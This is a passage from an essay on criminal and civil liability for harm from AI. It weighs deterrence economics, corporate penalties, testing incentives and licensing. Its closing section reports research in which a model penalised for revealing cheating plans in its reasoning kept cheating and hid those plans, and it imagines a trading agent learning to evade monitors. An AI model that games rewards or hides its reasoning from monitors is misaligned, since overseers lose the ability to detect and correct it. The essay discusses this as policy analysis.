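Some writers want convictions to have consequences for individuals as well. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that Uthmeier, when announcing his plan, raised the difficulty that a company cannot go to prison. Slabe replies that a conviction still affects the people behind the company, because shareholders lose money and officers' careers suffer. These effects may or may not make them more careful.

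### Case A under two of the proposals

Under Diamantis's rule, the chatbot's words in Case A would count as the company's. California makes it a felony to deliberately encourage someone to commit suicide, and if an employee had written the chatbot's side of the last conversation, the prosecutor would have a good case. She would still have to point to a pattern to prove that the encouragement was deliberate. Twelve similar replies in 1,000 test conversations might count as one, but the defence would stress the other 988. The company's crisis-line number and its plans for a fix would be almost irrelevant, because neither affects what the chatbot did.

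The pattern would be more convincing if the chatbot had encouraged suicide mainly when lonely users said they would cancel their subscriptions. That would look like an employee manipulating customers to benefit his employer. If the twelve replies had been responses to garbled prompts, a jury would probably see a malfunction.

Slabe's offence would be easier to prove. A death would surely meet any threshold for harm, and the company both developed and deployed the chatbot. Causation would still be in dispute, but under Slabe's proposal it would be enough to prove that the chatbot "materially contributed" to the harm. Depending on how courts read those words, jurors might be able to convict if they were sure from the logs that the chatbot had pushed the man towards suicide, even if they were not sure that he would otherwise have lived.

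The company would then have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. Its testing would count in its favour, but it would have to justify the early launch and the overdue fix, which would also be at issue if the head of product were tried for manslaughter. Without a good explanation, the company would probably be guilty, while the head of product could face only the ordinary manslaughter charge.

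The verdict would probably be different if the company had delayed the launch, fixed the defect and found no failures in 10,000 new test conversations, but a user had still died because of a reply nobody had anticipated. Slabe's defence is meant for such a company. Under Diamantis's rule, its lawyers would have to argue that one reply was not enough to show intent, and the 10,000 test conversations would help them as evidence of how the chatbot normally behaved.

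## Whether criminal penalties would deter

In Cases A and B, a trial could begin only after people had died. Much of the argument for prosecuting is therefore that a conviction might lead managers at other companies to test for longer or wait for a fix.

### Becker's model

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's model in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. The model assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from any other use of his time and money. On this view, criminals need not have different motives from other people, but they differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

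If the offender cares only about the average result, the threat of punishment works when

p × f > g

where p is the chance of punishment, f is its size and g is the gain from the offence.

Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by releasing a model early, and the chance of a conviction is 5%. A fine deters the company only if it exceeds $40 billion. But if the company is worth $30 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $1.5 billion, which is less than the gain no matter how large the fine. To deter the release, the state would have to raise the chance of conviction above 6.7% or take away the gain.

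The 5% is the product of three probabilities. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of killing someone, prosecutors bring charges over half of such deaths, and juries convict in half of those cases. If the offence were complete on the day of release, a conviction would not require a death, so the chance of conviction would rise to 25% and a fine of just over $8 billion would be enough to deter.

The legal maximum for a fine is usually far below what the company could afford. Ford faced at most $30,000 over the Pinto, and PG&E paid about $3.5 million after pleading guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter. US federal law lets a judge impose a fine of up to twice what the offender gained, which would be $4 billion in this example. Even then, the company would expect to profit if the chance of conviction were below 50%.

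The model seems to imply that a state could save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them enormously, because catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is cheap. This works only if offenders can pay and respond to a tiny chance of a vast penalty. Becker himself noted that people with judicial experience generally think the chance of punishment matters more than its size.

### Companies that cannot pay

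*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how liability affects people who can't pay all of it. The paper is about civil damages, but the same reasoning applies to fines. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he can lose no more than he has. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

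Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability. Under strict liability, care only reduces the chance that the company will have to pay.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of damage. A safety programme costing $10 million would leave a 1% chance of disaster, one costing $50 million would leave 0.5%, and one costing $200 million would leave 0.1%. The third is clearly best for society. It costs $190 million more than the first and prevents another $1.8 billion of expected damage.

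The developer itself expects to lose $60 million with the cheapest programme, which is the $10 million cost plus 1% of its $5 billion in assets. The most expensive programme costs $200 million even if it guarantees that no court will find the developer at fault. A developer that cares only about money therefore picks the cheapest one under either rule. If courts require the $200 million programme, the developer needs about $30 billion in assets before it would choose that programme under a negligence rule, and $37.5 billion under strict liability. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence gives the better incentive, but the company's wealth matters more than the choice of rule.

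The same reasoning favours a criminal offence with a defence for reasonable precautions, such as the one Slabe proposes, over one that convicts careful and careless companies alike.

The leading AI companies are much richer than the developer in this example. A company that investors may soon value at $2 trillion could pay for sixty deaths many times over. It could not pay for a million deaths, which would come to $10 trillion at $10 million each, and its shares would probably collapse after such a disaster. A start-up that publishes its weights might be unable to pay for even a few deaths.

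One remedy is to require anyone who engages in a dangerous activity to hold enough assets or insurance to cover the harm it might cause. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that such rules can improve decisions but may also exclude people with little money who would have done the work safely. Insurance encourages care if the insurer can observe what the customer does, and discourages it otherwise. An insurer can count the fire extinguishers in a building, but it would struggle to judge whether a developer had tested a new model properly.

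### Why prison changes the sum

Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, makes an economic case for prison because the fine needed to deter someone may exceed everything he owns. A fine that ruins a tester would barely affect a billionaire, and Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, accordingly concluded that the best fine is higher for a rich group than for a poor one. But a long prison sentence takes up much of a person's life, however rich he is.

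Suppose the head of product in Case A will receive a $2 million bonus if he launches on schedule, and the chance that he goes to prison for it is 5%. The threat would deter him if he would rather lose $40 million than serve the sentence, since 5% of $40 million is $2 million. He has never had $40 million, so in practice the threat works if he thinks a one-in-twenty chance of several years in prison is too great a risk to take for $2 million. Most people would think so, but a founder who stands to gain $1 billion might accept the same risk.

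Prison also punishes the person who made the decision. When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who approved the launch may already have left with his bonus.

An individual's chance of conviction is usually lower than the company's, because prosecutors have to prove what that person did and knew. Companies can also arrange for someone else to take the blame. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who interviewed pharmaceutical executives for *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), found that some companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". A statute that named the chief executive as the person who must approve each release would make it harder to shift the blame.

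The threat of prison might deter an executive who thinks AI may kill everyone, even though that worse fate has not stopped him. He may believe that his own restraint would barely reduce the danger, because his competitors would carry on, but whether he goes to prison depends on what he does himself. The same threat would also restrain his competitors, at least those within reach of the same courts. If Stuart Russell is right that the chief executives want to disarm but cannot do it alone, some of them might welcome a law that applied to all of them equally.

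### A harm that leaves nobody to punish

No one could be put on trial after human extinction, so a company that thinks only about its legal exposure would give that outcome no more weight than bankruptcy. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of killing thousands of people and a 1% chance of killing everyone. The threat of a manslaughter charge would give the company a reason to reduce the first risk, but it would lower the second only to the extent that the same precautions happen to reduce both.

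A penalty cannot deter anyone if nobody will be alive to impose it. To deter a catastrophe on that scale, the state has to punish something that happens before it. It could punish reckless endangerment, or the release of a model without a required test. This argument holds even if an offender whose recklessness causes harm deserves a harsher sentence than one whose recklessness happens to cause none.

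A specific rule is likely to deter better than a general charge of endangerment. To convict for endangerment in Case C, a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that five people's estimates showed a substantial risk. If the law had required a particular test, she could ask for the results.

### Certainty and severity

The best evidence on deterrence comes from ordinary crime. Nagin reviews it in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing.

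Three studies found little or no effect from harsher punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences. Raphael and Ludwig compared adult homicide arrests with juvenile ones, and Richmond with similar cities, and found no benefit. Lee and McCrary looked in Florida's records for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when young people move to the harsher adult courts, and found almost none. Hjalmarsson found in a national survey that when young men reached the age at which courts treat them as adults, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but they did not report committing less crime.

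The other two did find an effect. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction brings at least 25 years in prison. They compared people with two strikes to people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The first group's arrest rate was about 20% lower, though the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, the imminent threat of even a short jail term led people to pay overdue fines.

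Nagin infers that adding years to an already long sentence deters little, while a short sentence can deter a lot if it is likely to be imposed. The people who run AI companies currently face almost no chance of prison. If Nagin's results apply to them, a realistic prospect of one year would change their behaviour much more than raising a theoretical maximum from ten years to the twenty in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

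The results may not carry over to executives. Executives plan releases over months with legal advice, so they may respond to legal threats more rationally than an 18-year-old car thief. They also have more to lose from an arrest, which alone can be enough for a person to lose his job and his friends' good opinion. But police officers can deter a burglar by standing in the street, and nothing equivalent deters an executive unless someone inspects what happens inside his company.

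### What deters companies

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) pooled the research on companies. They found 265 relevant studies, covering offences such as price-fixing, pollution and breaches of workplace safety rules. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 suggested deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong.

The table shows their results for studies that compared companies at one point in time and reported correlations. Zero means no relationship, and a positive number means more enforcement went with less crime.

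| Measure | Studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combination of measures had a statistically significant effect. The estimate in the first row is too imprecise to show that punishment fails, because its interval includes both zero and effects larger than the average for the combination. Agencies also tend to inspect and punish the worst companies, which can make enforcement look useless or even harmful in studies of this kind. On the other hand, less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrence, so better research might show smaller benefits.

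Eight further studies compared groups of companies and found a large benefit from regulatory policy. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) later analysed 58 studies and again found that mixtures of measures had the most consistent effect. It recommends regular inspections along with efforts to educate the industry. A handbook chapter, also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), is more pessimistic. It finds that new laws do nothing by themselves, arrest and imprisonment work inconsistently, and fines seem to work only briefly and only when they are very high. These reviews draw on much the same research, so they are not independent.

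There is better evidence for inspections. California's safety agency randomly picks some dangerous workplaces to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4% at those workplaces compared with similar ones the agency had not picked. Publicity seems to help too. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied the federal safety agency's press releases about companies it had fined heavily, and estimated that one press release improved compliance at neighbouring workplaces as much as 210 inspections would. A criminal trial would bring far more publicity than a press release, even if the fine were small.

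Few studies have interviewed executives directly about deterrence. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes and compared their answers with how well the homes complied with the law. They found some evidence that fear of detection affects compliance, but none that the severity of punishment does.

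It is hard to measure whether corporate manslaughter laws save lives. Deaths at work in Britain had been falling for decades before the 2007 Act took effect, and a recession that began at about the same time shut down building sites. Roper (2018) reviewed the Act's first ten years and reported that most of the companies convicted were small or medium-sized. In parts of Australia, negligent company officers now face up to 25 years in prison over a death at work, according to Slabe. He admits that such offences rarely lead to convictions but says their purpose is to change how an industry behaves.

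None of these studies examined a setting like AI, where a regulator would face a handful of companies, each with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. A fine that was "very high" for a paper mill would be trivial for them. But having so few companies to watch makes it easier to make detection more certain. A few dozen inspectors could examine every major AI release, whereas California cannot inspect every building site each year. Public releases are also known the day they happen, so prosecutors would only have to discover what the company knew, though internal deployment is much easier to hide.

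### The incentive not to test

Criminal law usually treats someone who knew of a danger more harshly than someone who did not. The distinction is fair to defendants, but it gives a company a reason not to find out whether its AI system is dangerous.

In England the head of product in Case A would have been safer from prosecution if he had never ordered the suicide tests, because after *Rose* a prosecutor could not have relied on what they would have shown. Yet the twelve conversations that could convict him are also the reason the company began work on a fix. The threat of prosecution could discourage written warnings too. If the engineers in Case B know that their memo may send a manager to prison, they may mention the problem only in conversation, and the people who decide on the release may never hear about it.

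Ramakrishnan finds the same incentive to avoid testing in tort law, where test results can help a victim prove both that the product caused an injury and that the company knew it might. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face this incentive too, but regulators can order them to test or report. AI developers have had far less such supervision.

Fear of liability can affect how a company releases a model. A hosted service keeps logs, so investigators can see whether a criminal used it, but a company has no such record once it publishes the weights. A developer worried only about liability might therefore publish the weights so that nobody could trace an attack to its model. A rule based on fault discourages this, because choosing the more dangerous kind of release without a good reason is itself evidence of recklessness or negligence.

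Criminal penalties could discourage companies from testing for dangers, but this risk is easy to exaggerate. Companies also test to find out whether their products work, and wilful blindness gives little protection to someone who already suspects a defect. Still, a government that relies on companies to discover dangers should be careful about punishing those that do.

One solution is to require the tests. An inspector can easily establish that a company has no report, and the penalty for not having one could be higher than anything the company would risk by having one. A company may still run a weak test, so the law would have to specify what counts as sufficient or assign the testing to outside evaluators.

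A safe harbour could also help. American pilots who report an inadvertent breach of flying rules to a NASA database within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could stop prosecutors from using a promptly reported test result against the company, provided it did not release the model before dealing with the problem. The rule should not protect the head of product in Case A, whose fault was launching the model after seeing the result.

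Slabe's proposed offence would require the company to prove that it took reasonable precautions, so one that never tested would have very little to show the jury. Supporters of strict liability argue that their rule also removes the incentive to stay ignorant, since the company must pay regardless of fault. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm, so the company still has a reason not to produce the evidence.

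### Overcaution, hindsight, relocation and politics

A company may be too cautious because it bears the punishment for a harmful release, while most of the benefits of a good one go to other people. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks for code that could be useful or could help an attacker. A developer liable for every misuse will refuse, even if the user is probably innocent. He also cites evidence that after legislation shielded American vaccine manufacturers from liability, research flourished and several new vaccines reached the market.

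Recklessness and gross negligence leave more room for honest mistakes than strict liability does. But Slabe is too optimistic in thinking that a lab that takes safety seriously would have little to worry about, because nobody can yet say what proper care requires. An executive who does not know which conduct is criminal may avoid much that is lawful, particularly if the penalty is prison.

Jurors who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was easy to foresee. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those deciding in advance, 24% thought it should. Of those told that a flood had occurred, 57% considered the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Telling people to guard against hindsight did not reduce this effect.

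If jurors are that much harsher after the event, even a careful company has reason to fear a trial. The bias would be severe in Case B, because sixty deaths make a 1 in 10,000 risk look obvious. An endangerment trial in Case C would avoid this problem, but jurors might make the opposite mistake and assume the release was safe because nothing had gone wrong.

The objection that companies would relocate is weaker for hosted services than for open weights. A company that moves its headquarters abroad still wants American and British customers, and the UK's corporate manslaughter law can apply to foreign companies. A developer that publishes weights from a friendly country can reach the whole world without having staff or property anywhere else, and extradition would depend on that country's cooperation. Strict laws in one country could also slow careful companies there while less careful ones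 abroad catch up. That is a good argument for international agreement, but it does not justify allowing a company in California to do things that would be crimes if it did them for any other reason.

The worry about politics is harder to answer. An elected prosecutor can get good publicity by suing or charging an unpopular AI company, and could also spare a company whose owner supports the prosecutor's party. Vague offences make both abuses easier. England requires the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent to any corporate manslaughter case, which prevents frivolous prosecutions but makes that official's independence very important.

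### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely mainly on tort law. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, he argues for strict liability for harm from advanced AI. Slabe explains that Weil puts frontier AI development in the same class as keeping wild animals.

Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages when a model does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the risk of a disaster too large for any court to compensate. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion, and the same defect has a 10% chance of first causing an accident that does $50 million of damage. If the court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company can expect to pay $1 billion in punitive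 damages, which equals the expected loss from the disaster.

Weil's method is an ingenious way to give a company a reason to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to sue it. It also avoids criminal law's standard of proof. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in the example they are 200 times. The method also fails if the first accident is the catastrophe, or if nobody sues after a near miss. Hugging Face, for example, did not sue OpenAI over the July break-in. A prosecutor can bring a case even when the victim prefers to do business with the offender.

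Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether strict liability is necessary. Weil argues that a company is negligent only if it failed to take adequate precautions, so negligence law does not cover a company that took every known precaution while doing something too dangerous to do at all. Ramakrishnan argues that it does, citing the judge Lord Reid, who said in an English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground that if cricket could not be played there without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, and criminal recklessness can also cover the decision to release. Jurors may still find it easier to condemn a missing safeguard than a whole product.

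### Licences

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed because the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell explained when rules imposed in advance work better than liability afterwards. Regulation works better when those who cause harm could not pay for it or might escape a lawsuit. If they know much more about the risks than the regulator does, liability is the better choice, and it is often cheaper because the state acts only when something goes wrong. Both conditions for regulation hold for catastrophic AI risks. But AI companies know far more than any government does, so a regulator without access to their staff and models would make poor decisions.

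Licensing would still need criminal law to punish companies that ignore the regulator, but it would give prosecutors a much simpler case. They would only have to prove that the company released the model without permission, not that the model was dangerous or that an executive foresaw a death. They can convict an unlicensed pharmacist in much the same way, without proving that a customer was harmed. In Becker's terms, the chance of conviction might rise from 5% to 90%, and a fine of $2.3 billion would then be enough to deter a company that hoped to gain $2 billion.

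Requiring approval before release would delay every developer, including those whose models are harmless. A regulator that fears blame for approving a dangerous model, but not for delaying a useful one, will also be too cautious. Exempting models below a capability threshold would reduce the harm from these delays.

### Deterring the AI agent itself

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in 'Hard AI Crime', consider harm for which no human deserves punishment. Their example is an AI trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. The agent cannot meaningfully be blamed, but they argue that it can be deterred. They call such an agent *machina economica*, a machine version of the self-interested person in economic models, because it can weigh a penalty when deciding what to do. Their scheme for deterring such agents would be separate from criminal law because it does not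 involve blame.

Becker's formula could apply to such an agent almost literally. Suppose the agent receives 100 points of reward for manipulating the market, and a monitoring system detects one attempt in five. With a penalty of more than 500 points, the agent would lose more than it gained on average. A developer can also test the agent on thousands of simulated trades and penalise it each time it manipulates the market, which the police could not do with a human trader.

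The proposal depends on the agent responding to the penalty after training. Many AI agents act on habits formed in training rather than calculating rewards as they work, and those habits may not carry over to a situation the developer never simulated. The developer also has to build the penalty in, so the state would still need a way to make it do so.

A more serious problem is that an agent can avoid a penalty by avoiding detection. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning the plan. If the trading agent also learned to hide its plans and the monitor caught only one attempt in fifty, the penalty would have to rise from 500 points to 5,000, which would give the agent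 an even stronger reason to hide them.
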